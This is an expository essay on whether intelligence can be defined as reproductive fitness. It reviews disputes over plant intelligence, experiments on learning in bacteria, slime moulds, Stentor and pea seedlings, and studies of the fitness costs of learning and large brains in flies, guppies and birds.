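The most recent dispute is about history. In 2024 Sharon Kingsland and Lincoln Taiz accused defenders of plant intelligence of misusing famous scientists, partly through fake quotations. One of these attributes to Darwin the view that intelligence is based on "how efficient a species becomes at doing the things they need ...". That is close to the fitness definition, so Darwin's support would help its defenders. Trewavas, who had used the sentence twice, replied that it accurately summarises Darwin's views and that whether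 Darwin wrote those exact words is irrelevant.

The disputed sentence summarizes Darwin poorly. His discussion of intelligence, in an 1881 book, was about earthworms that pull leaves into their burrows. By Trewavas's own account, Darwin found that about 80 to 85% of the worms pulled pointed leaves in by the tip, tested this with paper triangles, and concluded that the worms had some intelligence. His colleague George Romanes held that we can safely infer intelligence only when an individual profits from its own experience, and Darwin answered that worms might do so by trying one way after another. Both were discussing what individual worms do, whereas the disputed sentence is about how well a species survives. Darwin did mention plants, but as an example of how hard intelligence is to judge, since even they "might sometimes be thought" to act intelligently when their leaves turn back to the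 light. Kingsland and Taiz's complaint about the scholarship is therefore fair, though it has no bearing on what plants can do.

### What a word loses when it applies to all life

According to the triviality objection, "intelligent" stops being a useful distinction if it applies to all life. Information theory gives one way to measure the loss. If a word applies to a share p of the things under discussion, learning that it applies to a particular one conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information. That is three bits for a word that applies to one species in eight, and one bit for a word that applies to half of them. If "intelligent" applies to every species, p is 1 and calling a species intelligent conveys no information. The word would still distinguish living things from nonliving ones, but "alive" already does that.

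In *Intelligence*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagines a critic who asks how we can be sure that plants, stones, storms and streams are not intelligent in ways nobody has thought of. Minsky replies that it is a bad idea "to use the same word for different things" unless they are alike in important ways. He says that "intelligence" usually means the ability to solve hard problems, and that plants and streams do not seem good at the kinds of problems people have in mind.

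The critic then brings up coral reefs, which are larger than the pyramids. Minsky answers that the animals never solved the problem of how to build reefs, just as no individual bird discovered how to fly. Each uses a solution that evolved. Minsky doesn't call evolution intelligent either, because people also use the word for speed and efficiency, and evolution is very slow. Minsky's position contradicts Bruiger's view that an inherited solution is as intelligent as any other if it serves the organism.

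A defender of plant intelligence can accept Minsky's rule and argue that plants and animals are alike in an important way, since both change what they do to improve their chances of survival. The rule does not determine which likenesses are important. In another essay, *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, Minsky says that people who want to reserve the word "mind" for certain processes should specify which ones. Critics who deny that plants are intelligent should likewise be able to say what a plant would have to do to qualify.

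Defenders can also point out that a property can be universal without being trivial. Every living cell has a metabolism, yet the word is still useful to physiologists because metabolisms differ in rate and kind. A mouse, for example, burns far more energy per gram than an elephant. Intelligence might vary in a similar way, and Calvo, Gagliano and colleagues (2019), in *Plants are intelligent, here's how*, emphasise that it varies among individuals of the same species. Biologists could then ask how quickly a plant detects a water shortage, how many signals it can combine and how well it chooses between two needs, instead of asking whether it is intelligent.

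This is a good reply, but it needs a scale. Physiologists can measure the metabolism of a mouse, an elephant and a yeast cell in watts, whereas biologists have no agreed unit of intelligence. Counting offspring would give every organism a number, but it would also bring back the ranking objection. Comparisons within a species are easier, because two seedlings of the same weed face similar problems with similar bodies. The measures suggested for a water-stressed plant are also quite specific, and a result such as "detects drought within an hour" is informative whether or not we call it intelligent.

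Trewavas also replies that the ordinary word "intelligence" was made to describe humans. IQ tests measure aptitude for school, and people overlook what plants do because most of it is growth, which is too slow to see without time-lapse film. He adds that Alfred Binet, who devised the first intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, had earlier written a book about single-celled organisms in which he concluded that they were intelligent.

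The charge of human bias is fair against anyone who denies that plants are intelligent because they would fail an IQ test. It is less convincing against ordinary usage. People call crows, dogs and octopuses intelligent, although none of these animals could take an IQ test and an octopus's body is very different from a person's. They don't call mosses intelligent, or the human knee-jerk reflex. Ordinary speakers seem to be responding, however vaguely, to something about how behaviour is produced, and not just to how closely an animal resembles them.

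Trewavas nevertheless claims that plants meet one of the Collins English Dictionary's definitions of intelligence, the ability to perceive something and understand its meaning. Trewavas argues that a plant perceives dry soil and shows that it has understood the meaning by growing more roots. But this relies on a technical sense of "meaning" from theoretical biology, in which a signal's meaning is the function it serves, and by that standard a thermostat would also understand cold. Dictionaries also define intelligence as good mental capacity, but Trewavas sets that sense aside because we cannot communicate with other species to find out whether they have it. A dictionary cannot settle whether plants are intelligent if we choose one definition and then reinterpret its main word.

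### Disagreements about words and about facts

Banning the word "intelligence" would help separate the verbal part of this dispute from the rest. Both sides accept the findings about glutamate, calcium waves and defences in distant leaves when thale cress is wounded. As Rosciglione observes, they disagree only about whether to call this cognitive information processing or sophisticated physiology. Taiz and Trewavas would even agree that all organisms are intelligent, if the word means taking in and processing information.

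Much of the argument about memory is over what the word means, too. Robinson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there is no solid evidence that plants have a memory, while Trewavas lists five kinds. Botanists have long known that some plants flower only after a period of cold, so something in the plant must keep a record of the winter. Both sides can accept Rosciglione's description of this as a well-established physiological memory that by itself implies nothing about cognition.

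Pecere (2026) shows in *Plant cognition after Darwin* that the issue was already familiar and controversial in the nineteenth century, and that today's debates rest partly on ideas available since then. Botanists have learned a great deal about plants since that time without settling the dispute, so evidence alone probably cannot decide how to use the word "intelligent".

The choice of words can still have practical consequences. Trewavas writes that recognising plants as intelligent helps conservation and contributed to Swiss law on the dignity of plants. But if all life is intelligent, so is the bacterium that causes cholera, and nobody wants to conserve it for that reason. In research, the test is whether the word helps anyone predict something new. Robinson and colleagues say it does not. They argue that if climate models are incomplete, it is because biologists still have much to learn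 about how plants respond and interact, not because the models overlook plant intelligence. Rosciglione applies a similar test to terms such as "plant synapse" and prefers the older physiological vocabulary wherever the new terms lead to the same predictions. Trewavas's 2003 prediction could pass this test if thinking of plants as intelligent led researchers to run informative experiments they would otherwise have missed.

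Other disagreements would remain even if nobody used the word "intelligent". The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that plants and bacteria respond to present conditions in a hardwired, inflexible way. Segundo Ortin and Calvo, in *Are Plants Cognitive*, reply that the evidence shows plant behaviour is in many ways analogous to animal behaviour. They disagree about what a plant will do when conditions change, which experiments can test. Experiments could also test Firn's claim about organs by blocking the signals between roots and leaves to see whether the plant still adjusts as a whole.

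Rosciglione proposes a threshold that would make such experiments relevant. "Intelligence" would mean flexible, adaptive problem solving when more than one response is available, and would not imply consciousness. "Cognition" would require an organism to combine several signals according to context, choose flexibly between responses, use information from beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in ways that a simple link between stimulus and response can't describe. Being adaptive would not be enough, so ordinary metabolism would fail, and root growth would be a candidate only if it met the other criteria.

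This is a better use of the words than Bruiger's, because an experiment can show that a living thing doesn't qualify. The threshold is not entirely objective, since observers may disagree about when a stimulus-response description stops being simple. A bacterium that compares sugar levels over a few seconds uses information from beyond the present moment, but a short rule describes its behavior.

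Rosciglione goes too far in concluding that the controversy does not ultimately arise from conflicting observations. The review itself reports two results that no definition of intelligence will reconcile. One laboratory found associative learning in pea plants. Another, using larger samples and observers who did not know how each plant had been trained, did not find it.

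## Experiments on learning in organisms without brains

An experimenter can test for learning by giving genetically identical organisms different experiences and then putting them in the same situation. If the groups behave differently, inherited rules alone cannot explain the difference, because all the organisms inherited the same ones. But the difference may last only a few seconds, and something other than learning, such as fatigue, may have caused it.

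### Bacterial chemotaxis

Biologists call swimming towards or away from chemicals chemotaxis, and in *E. coli* they know which molecules are responsible. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, each run lasts about a second and each tumble about a tenth of a second. Sugar affects the tumbling in three steps:

1. Sugar binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, and the receptor changes shape.
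2. The new shape makes CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptor, less active. CheA's job is to start a reaction that adds phosphate to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate makes the cell tumble. When there is less of it, the cell swims on for longer.

With these steps alone, a cell surrounded by sugar would hardly ever tumble, even if there was more sugar in another direction. A second process prevents this, in which one enzyme adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors and another removes them. The tags make the receptors more active, which cancels the effect of the sugar. According to *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, the tags change with a delay, which gives the cell a short-term memory. The sugar on the receptors reflects the current sugar level, while the tags reflect the level a few seconds ago.

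In a simplified model, s is the present sugar level, m is the level that the tags record, and τ is the delay:

dm/dt = (s − m) / τ

The larger the gap s − m, the less often the cell tumbles. Suppose τ is three seconds and the sugar suddenly rises by one unit. The gap is 1 at first, 0.37 after three seconds and 0.05 after nine, so the cell soon tumbles at its usual rate again, although the sugar is still high. If the sugar instead rises steadily by 0.1 units a second, the gap settles at 0.3 and the cell keeps making longer runs. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* calls the return to the usual rate "perfect adaptation" and notes that the response therefore depends on differences in concentration, not on the level.

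If we put two identical cells in the same drop, one from sugary water and one from plain water, they would tumble at different rates for a few seconds and then at the same rate. Each cell adjusts to its own experience, which is enough for Stenhouse's definition of intelligence, but it inherits the rule for adjusting, so the adjustment would not count towards intelligence on Chollet's measure. This is better described as an adaptive response than as learning because the experience doesn't change the rule. Once the tags have adjusted, the cell reacts to the next rise in sugar much as it reacted to the last one. The memory's short duration is a weaker reason, because any minimum duration for learning would be arbitrary.

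### Anticipation that evolved

*E. coli* can also respond to a change before it happens. When the bacterium enters a mammal's mouth, it warms to 37°C at once but runs short of oxygen only later, in the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, tested whether warmth alone makes it prepare for the lack of oxygen. They warmed bacteria from 25°C to 37°C in a vessel with plenty of oxygen, measured gene activity across the genome, and compared it with the activity when they removed the oxygen. They ran each experiment twice.

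The bacteria's responses to warming and to losing oxygen were similar, with a correlation of 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between their responses to losing oxygen and to saltier or otherwise more concentrated surroundings was only 0.11. The warmed bacteria turned down genes for using oxygen even though oxygen was abundant, which makes sense only if warmth usually comes before a shortage of oxygen.

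Tagkopoulos and colleagues showed that the chemistry of the cell does not force the two responses to occur together. They grew bacteria in conditions where oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did, the reverse of what happens in the gut. In fewer than a hundred generations, the population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions increased by more than 50%. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. After 44 minutes, it was 0.39 and 0.06.

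Tagkopoulos and colleagues describe this as "a true associative learning paradigm", but the experiment doesn't show that any single cell learned. Once the old response had stopped working, bacteria with a weaker link grew faster and left more descendants, until they made up most of the population. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) note in *Habituation in non-neural organisms* that researchers disagree about whether to call such cases learning or adaptation, since in most of the experiments the response evolved over many generations.

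The same paper by Tagkopoulos and colleagues shows how complicated a response can become without individuals learning. They simulated cells in which networks of genes and proteins mutated at random, and cells that gathered more energy reproduced faster. In one simulated world, food appeared shortly after either of two signals, but not when both came together. The cells evolved to make the food-harvesting protein at the right time. Only 11 of the 31 links in the best network were essential.

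Tagkopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some unknown feature of the wild, rather than the journey into the gut, might have produced the link in the real bacteria. Anticipation may also be rare. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a search in another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, across 203 pairs of growth conditions, for cases where one condition switched on genes that the bacterium would need only in the other. The researchers found just two possible cases, and suspected that the clearer one arose because the bacterium cannot tell two similar foods apart. However, the conditions in many of these pairs may never follow each other in nature, which would leave nothing to anticipate.

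### Slime moulds that slow down on schedule

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a better candidate for individual learning. It is a single cell with many nuclei, can grow to several square metres, and crawls in search of food. Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, let pieces of slime mould crawl along narrow lanes in warm, damp air. They then made the air cooler and drier three times, for ten minutes each, usually an hour apart. The slime moulds slowed down each time.

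The air then stayed warm and damp, but many slime moulds slowed again when the fourth dry spell would have come. Saigusa and colleagues compared 43 slime moulds that had been through the three dry spells with 39 that had not, and the average speed of the 43 fell significantly at that point. In a larger set of 121 trials with hourly intervals, 60% of the slime moulds slowed on schedule at least once and 10% three times. The effect also appeared at other intervals between 30 and 90 minutes.

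Saigusa and colleagues explain this with a model in which the cell contains many chemical cycles with different natural rhythms. For each one:

dθ/dt = ω + k × H(t) × sin(2πθ) + noise

- **θ** is how far the cycle has got, from 0 at its start to 1 at its end.
- **ω** is its natural frequency.
- **H(t)** is 1 during a dry spell and 0 otherwise, and **k** is the strength of the effect.

A cycle speeds the cell up most when θ is 0 and slows it down most when θ is 0.5, and each dry spell pushes every cycle towards 0.5. If the dry spells come every hour, a cycle that takes an hour is at about the same point each time, so the pushes add up. All the hourly cycles then reach their slow point together an hour after the last dry spell, and the cell slows down. The cycles later drift out of step.

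Keeping a rhythm does not by itself show learning, because a playground swing also keeps its rhythm after someone stops pushing it. But a swing has only one rhythm, whereas the slime mould picked up several from experience. A simple mechanism does not rule out learning, since animals' brains work by chemistry too. A stronger doubt concerns how much the slime mould retains. After it had stopped slowing down, one more dry spell could make it slow again an hour later, which looks like recall. But this happened only with the hourly rhythm and not with intervals of 40 or 80 minutes, so Saigusa and colleagues say it is unclear whether the slime mould can really recall anything.

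Changes that repeat every 30 to 90 minutes are also uncommon in nature. Saigusa and colleagues infer from this that the slime mould has a general capacity for learning rhythms. Its slowing on schedule could equally be a side effect of chemical cycles that the cell has for other reasons, and the experiment did not test whether the slowing helps it survive.

### Habituation in slime moulds

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, as when people who live near a railway stop noticing the trains. Boisseau and colleagues tested for it by making slime moulds cross a small bridge of jelly to reach food once a day for five days. The bridge contained bitter quinine for 140 slime moulds, caffeine for 70, and nothing unpleasant for 200.

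On the first day, slime moulds took about four hours to cross a quinine bridge, compared with about one hour for a plain one. By the end of the training, they crossed the quinine bridge twice as fast. The caffeine group crossed quickly from the start but at first waited almost five hours before touching the bridge, and this delay also shrank.

Two further tests made fatigue an unlikely explanation. On the sixth day, slime moulds used to either quinine or caffeine still avoided the other substance. After two more days with plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as strongly as on the first day, although the caffeine group's avoidance of caffeine had only partly returned. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* later confirmed the quinine result. Unlike the warmed bacteria, each slime mould changed its response within its own lifetime.

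The main objection is that the slime mould may have absorbed the chemical and become less sensitive to it. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues investigated this with salt, another repellent, in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds* (2019). They cut 20 slime moulds in half and fed one half of each on salted oats for six days, so the two groups had the same genes. The salt-fed halves stopped avoiding salt and contained about ten times as much sodium as the others. Those with the most sodium avoided salt least.

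Boussard and colleagues then dried trained and untrained slime moulds and kept them dormant for a month. After being revived, 94 of 100 trained pieces crossed a salty bridge within a day, compared with 54 of 98 untrained ones. Finally, they made untrained slime moulds absorb salt water for two hours. These were as slow as others to start exploring a salty dish, but then spread faster. The absorbed salt therefore reproduced part of the effect of six days' training.

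Earlier work from the same group fits this explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?* reports that when Audrey Dussutour's team fused pieces of slime mould, a single salt-trained piece was enough to make the whole fused slime mould tolerate salt. Fluid flows between the fused pieces and could carry the sodium.

An absorbed chemical can change behaviour without being a memory in the usual sense, although Boussard and colleagues call the salt absorbed by the slime mould a "circulating memory". Someone who often walks barefoot grows thick skin on their feet and stops avoiding gravel. This change comes from experience, does not reduce their response to cold water, and fades if they go back to wearing shoes. It would pass the tests used on the slime mould, but most people would call it toughening rather than learning.

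The slime mould's case may involve more than absorption. The study that confirmed the quinine result found that the tubes carrying fluid through the cell changed from a tree shape to a mesh during training. The researchers argue that this network also matters for the memory. Until someone finds out how absorption or the change in the tubes affects the slime mould's movement, Boisseau and colleagues' experiment is good evidence of a lasting effect of experience but weaker evidence of learning in the sense that applies to a crow.

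### Learning in other single cells

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped cell, about a millimetre long, that lives in ponds. It contracts when jolted, which protects it but stops it feeding. If the jolts continue and do no harm, it gradually stops contracting. David Wood found in 1969 that it habituates faster the second time, even after its original response has recovered. Absorption cannot explain this habituation, because the stimulus is touch.

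Researchers have begun to identify the molecules involved. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that two drugs that block the production of new proteins made *Stentor* habituate faster, although such drugs tend to impair memory in animals. According to Gadye in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, a possible explanation is that the cell learns by attaching chemical tags to proteins it already has, and that making fewer new proteins leaves more energy for this.

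UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes this machinery as similar to that of neurons and suggests that learning may be a fundamental feature of life. That goes well beyond the evidence, because cells tag proteins for many purposes besides learning, and *Stentor* is more closely related to animals than to bacteria.

Associative learning, in which an organism comes to treat one event as a sign of another, is harder to demonstrate. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes an experiment in which Samuel Gershman of Harvard University and colleagues tested a few dozen *Stentor* cells at a time. Every 45 seconds they gave the cells a weak tap, followed one second later by a strong one. After about ten pairs, more cells contracted at the weak tap, but this response faded with further pairs.

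A strong tap might simply make a cell contract more readily at any tap. To show an association, experimenters have to compare these cells with others that receive just as many weak and strong taps at unrelated times. The later decline is less of a problem, because the cells could have been habituating to both taps.

In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with edible bacteria into water containing *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, and found that the cells later gathered around a clean wire. Donald Jensen replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that scientists should reconsider the view that single cells cannot form associations. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes an experiment in which cells learned to respond to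 a tone paired with an electric shock and remembered it for at least a day, but adds that other attempts to condition such cells with shocks or heat failed.

### Pea seedlings in a maze

The best-known claim of associative learning in plants comes from Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm of the tube and then a blue light came on for an hour. The light was always in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for the others. The arm with the light changed between sessions, so only the fan predicted where the light would be.

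On the fourth day there was no light, and the seedlings grew into one arm or the other. All 19 controls, which had no fan that day, grew into the arm where they had last received light. For the other 26, the researchers placed the fan so that it predicted light in the opposite arm. Of those trained with the fan and light in the same arm, 62% grew towards the fan, and of those trained with them in different arms, 69% grew away from it. In total, 17 of the 26 grew into the arm where the fan predicted light.

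The large difference from the controls has another possible explanation. If wind merely disrupts a seedling's growth towards the last light, about half of the 26 would grow each way, and 17 or more would grow into the predicted arm by chance about 8% of the time. The first experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the fan had some effect than that the seedlings had learned what it signalled. In a second experiment, most seedlings trained during their daytime again grew towards the fan, but only 47% and 20% of those in the two groups trained at other times did.

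Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the main experiment with 103 trained seedlings and 100 controls, not counting plants that had grown too fast or too slowly. An observer who took no other part in the experiment recorded which arm each plant had entered. Markel found no significant difference between trained seedlings and controls, whether the fan and light had been together or apart. Markel also found no significant effect of fans on growth towards light.

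But the controls in this experiment grew towards the last light only slightly more often than away from it. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) argued in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that this made the test unsuitable, because Pavlov's dogs could learn that a sound meant food only if food reliably made them salivate, and light did not reliably attract Markel's peas. They suggested that Markel had placed the plants too close together, so each received stray light from its neighbours.

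In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) answered that the light inside each tube was much brighter than any stray light. Markel found the original controls more surprising, because an hour of light from one side barely starts to bend a thale cress seedling, and these peas had also received light from the other side. Markel had used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable, and accepted that the replacement might respond less strongly to light.

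Gagliano and colleagues are right that Markel's result does not refute theirs. Light hardly attracted the plants in Markel's experiment, so the experiment cannot show much about whether they learn to predict it. Markel's check on the fans has the same weakness. But a failed replication can leave a claim unsupported without disproving it. *Debunking a myth* cites a review that found mixed results in earlier experiments on plant conditioning, most from the 1960s, and no replication of the positive ones. A convincing test would need controls that reliably follow the light and enough seedlings to tell 65% from 50%.

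A more recent claim concerns *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves at night and when something touches them. *Scientists Discover Plants Can “Count”*, from SciTechDaily, reports that Peter Vishton and Paige Bartosh repeatedly gave mimosas two days with 12 hours of light each, followed by a day of darkness. After about five cycles, the plants moved more in the hours before dawn on days when light was due than on the dark day. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied day length between 12 and 24 hours, but not outside that range. Vishton concludes that the plants track the number of events rather than the time. Piacente (2026), in *¿Las plantas son capaces de contar?*, adds that this does not mean the plants use numbers or an inner language.

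A simpler explanation is that light causes a substance to build up in the plant that reduces movement and breaks down in the dark. Its level would be highest after two lit days, just before the dark one, so the plant would move least at the right time without having learned the cycle. This would not easily explain why the pattern took about five cycles to appear, unless the plants were also slowly adjusting to their new surroundings. Giving other plants lit and dark days in random order would help test this explanation. If they also moved less after two lit days in a row, the plants on the three-day cycle would not have learned anything from it.

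### Fitness and learning come apart

These experiments support only part of Trewavas's view that everything alive is intelligent because everything alive learns. *Stentor* changes its response to a tap because of earlier taps, and the slime mould changes its response to quinine, though perhaps partly because it absorbs the quinine. The bacterial experiments do not show an individual changing its rule, and the evidence that peas learn by association is weak. But bacteria, slime moulds and peas all reproduce successfully, so we cannot tell from their success which of them learn.

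Even within one species of slime mould, a strain that inherits indifference to quinine may leave as many descendants as one that has to habituate to it. Counting descendants would then not distinguish the two strains, but an experimenter could tell them apart on the first day, because only the second would hesitate at the quinine bridge.

Fitness can also rise without learning. In an experiment by Tagkopoulos and colleagues, bacteria grew much faster after selection weakened their inherited link between warmth and low oxygen. A cell that had to learn the new pattern might have grown more slowly, because it would have lost time to early mistakes.

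Even when experience improves survival, learning may not be the reason. Boussard and colleagues revived some slime moulds after a year of dormancy instead of a month. About 52% of the salt-trained ones survived, compared with 16% of the others. That is a large difference in fitness between organisms with the same genes, but better choices can't explain it, because dormant slime moulds don't make choices. The salt they had absorbed may have protected them directly. To measure what learning contributes to reproduction, experimenters would have to compare organisms that differ only in their ability to learn.

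## Do learning and large brains bring more descendants?

If intelligence and reproductive success were the same thing, animals that learned better would leave more descendants. Biologists can test this by breeding animals for better learning or larger brains and measuring how well they survive and reproduce. Breeding also changes the animals' bodies, so these experiments don't completely isolate the ability to learn, but they come closer than comparisons between species.

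### Fruit flies bred for learning

Female fruit flies tend to avoid laying eggs on food that contains bitter quinine. In 2002 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported that they had used this habit to breed better learners. In every generation they offered flies an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine. A few hours later they offered fresh jellies without quinine and kept only the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They varied which flavour was bitter, so an inherited liking for one fruit would not have helped for long.

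Eight populations of 150 adults went through this procedure, and eight control populations did not. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter hours earlier. They had evolved both faster learning and better memory.

In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki then tested whether better learning came with a disadvantage. When larvae had to compete with another strain for scarce food, those from the selected populations consistently did worse than those from the control populations. Flies must survive as larvae before they can reproduce, so the better learners could have lower expected fitness where food is scarce.

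Under the original procedure, however, the better learners left more descendants, because the experimenters threw away the eggs of flies that had not learned. The same flies, with the same ability to learn about quinine, could therefore have higher or lower fitness than the controls, depending on whether good learning or a good start as a larva mattered more.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that the selected flies also had lifespans about 15% shorter than those of the controls. Flies selected instead for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Because the trade-off appeared under both kinds of selection, the first result is less likely to have been an accident of one set of populations.

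Better learning does not always have such large drawbacks. *Nasonia* wasps lay their eggs in the pupae of flies, and *What are the costs of learning?* reports on wasps bred to link a cue with a host quickly. They lived as long as the control wasps and were just as fertile. But the ability declined over generations once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests that it had a small disadvantage they did not detect.

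Reproduction can also improve while learning stays the same. The fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura* is native to Europe and has spread to Chile. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* describes a test in which flies could lay eggs on banana or strawberry jelly, one of which contained quinine during training. The introduced flies did better overall because they laid more eggs, but they were no better at learning which jelly to avoid. Counting only the eggs laid on the right jelly would have made them look like better learners.

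### When learning pays

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, separated two kinds of change that have opposite effects on the value of learning. If the best action differs from one generation to the next, an inherited preference soon goes out of date, which favours learning. But if conditions change so fast that yesterday's experience is a poor guide to today, learning is useless too.

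The argument needs only two probabilities. Let f be the probability that the action that is usually best is the best one this time, and let r be the probability that an individual's experience points to the best action. An animal with a fixed preference is right with probability f, and one that follows its experience is right with probability r. If a right choice brings B extra offspring and the ability to learn costs c offspring, learning pays when:

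(r − f) × B > c

Suppose an animal that learns from experience chooses correctly 90% of the time, a correct choice brings ten extra offspring, and learning reduces offspring by one. If an animal with a fixed preference for the usual best action is right 60% of the time, the learner's better choices bring three more offspring on average, for a net gain of two. If the fixed preference is right 85% of the time, better choices bring only half an offspring more, so the animal with the fixed preference leaves more young, even though the learner is equally good at learning in both environments.

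Dunlap and Stephens tested the idea on populations of fruit flies over 30 generations, again by choosing which eggs to keep. They varied how often the same food was the right one and how often the flies' experience with quinine pointed to the right food. The flies evolved either to learn from experience or to have a fixed preference, depending on which was more reliable.

The same approach can explain why animals learn some things more easily than others. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) varied how reliably colour and smell predicted quinine for populations of flies. After 40 generations, some lines learned more readily from colour and others from smell. Both kinds of fly could learn, so a test that used only smells would have been misleading about which was cleverer.

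Experimenters can measure the benefit of learning more directly by changing whether there is anything to learn, rather than changing the animals. In 2000 Reuven Dukas and Elizabeth Bernays gave grasshoppers a choice between a balanced food and a poor one. For some, the balanced food always had the same colour, taste and position, while for others these cues changed at random. The grasshoppers with consistent cues grew about 20% faster. Both groups were the same kind of grasshopper and had the same foods, so learning is a good explanation for the difference, although growth is only a proxy for offspring.

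### Guppies bred for larger brains

Brain size is a cruder measure than a learning test, but biologists have followed its effects much further. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, started with three groups of 75 pairs of guppies, a small freshwater fish. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first. They then measured the parents' brain size relative to body length and bred from the young of the top and bottom 20% of pairs. This produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines, whose relative brain sizes differed by about 9% after two generations.

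Large-brained female fish did better than small-brained ones in a test that required them to link food with the number of shapes on a card. But large-brained fish had smaller guts and about 19% fewer young in their first brood. This fits the expensive-tissue hypothesis that a large brain uses energy the animal could have used for other organs or offspring.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test showed that larger brains lead to better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. The doubt is reasonable for a single test with food as the reward, because a bolder or calmer fish may score well without learning any faster, and large-brained guppies explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress. Still, later tests support a link with learning. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*,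 researchers gave 96 females a choice between two cues and repeatedly switched which one led to food. Brain size predicted how well the fish learned and remembered, but not whether they found an efficient strategy for handling the switches.

A larger brain might make up for smaller broods by keeping the fish alive. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of large- and small-brained males and females. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies in the wild. Thirteen weeks later about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Males survived at about the same rate whatever their brain size (38% and 40%). The researchers suggest that bright colours cancelled any advantage for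 large-brained males, which are more colourful and so easier to see.

Without predators, though, the small-brained guppies lived longer. For *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies from the same lines in separate tanks with plenty of food. The large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average and the small-brained ones for 1,274.

These results allow a rough calculation of which females would leave more young. Suppose females have a brood every 13 weeks. Small-brained females have ten young per brood and a 44% chance of surviving each interval, while large-brained females have 8.1 young and a 50% chance. If all the females have their first brood before the predator arrives, 100 small-brained females eventually produce about 1,770 young and 100 large-brained females about 1,630. If they have their first brood after 13 weeks with the predator, the large-brained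 females produce more, about 820 compared with 770. Real guppies breed more often than this, and the difference in brood size may not last beyond the first brood. But the calculation shows that the timing of the predator's arrival can change which kind of fish has higher fitness without changing which kind learns better.

Evolution may also be able to improve cognition without reducing the number of young. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* describes other guppies that were bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, rather than a larger brain overall. These fish did better in several cognitive tests, and nobody has reported that they have smaller guts or fewer young. The first guppies may therefore have had smaller guts and fewer young because breeding enlarged their whole brain, including parts that did little for learning.

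### Brain size and survival across species

*Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) compared adult death rates in 303 wild populations of 224 bird species. It measured each species' brain size relative to the size expected for its body weight, and accounted for differences between regions and groups of related birds. Species with relatively large brains had lower death rates. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007), for example, 6 to 12% of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35% of willow ptarmigans, which weigh about the same but have much smaller brains.

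This supports the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that large brains help animals survive by letting them change their behaviour when conditions change. It does not show that large-brained birds leave more descendants. Sol (2007) points out that species with high adult mortality make up for it with a greater capacity to reproduce. In a stable population where 9% of adults die each year, each pair has to add an average of 0.18 new adults a year to replace them. If 35% die each year, each pair has to add 0.7. But adults live about 11 years on average in the first population and about three in the second, so in both cases a pair adds about two new adults over its lifetime, as in any stable population.

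Comparisons between species also leave cause and effect uncertain. Large brains may help birds live longer, or long-lived birds may gain more from a large brain because they have more years to use what they learn. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* found that parrots with relatively large brains live longer. This fits either explanation, although the researchers interpret it as support for the first, known as the buffer hypothesis.

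*Slowly but Surely* reports that young primates survive better in large-brained species, even though large brains delay reproduction and the young must therefore live longer before they can breed.

Large-brained animals start breeding late, but their young are more likely to reach adulthood, which can make up for the delay. Although their populations have a lower maximum growth rate, an individual does not necessarily have fewer surviving offspring over its lifetime.

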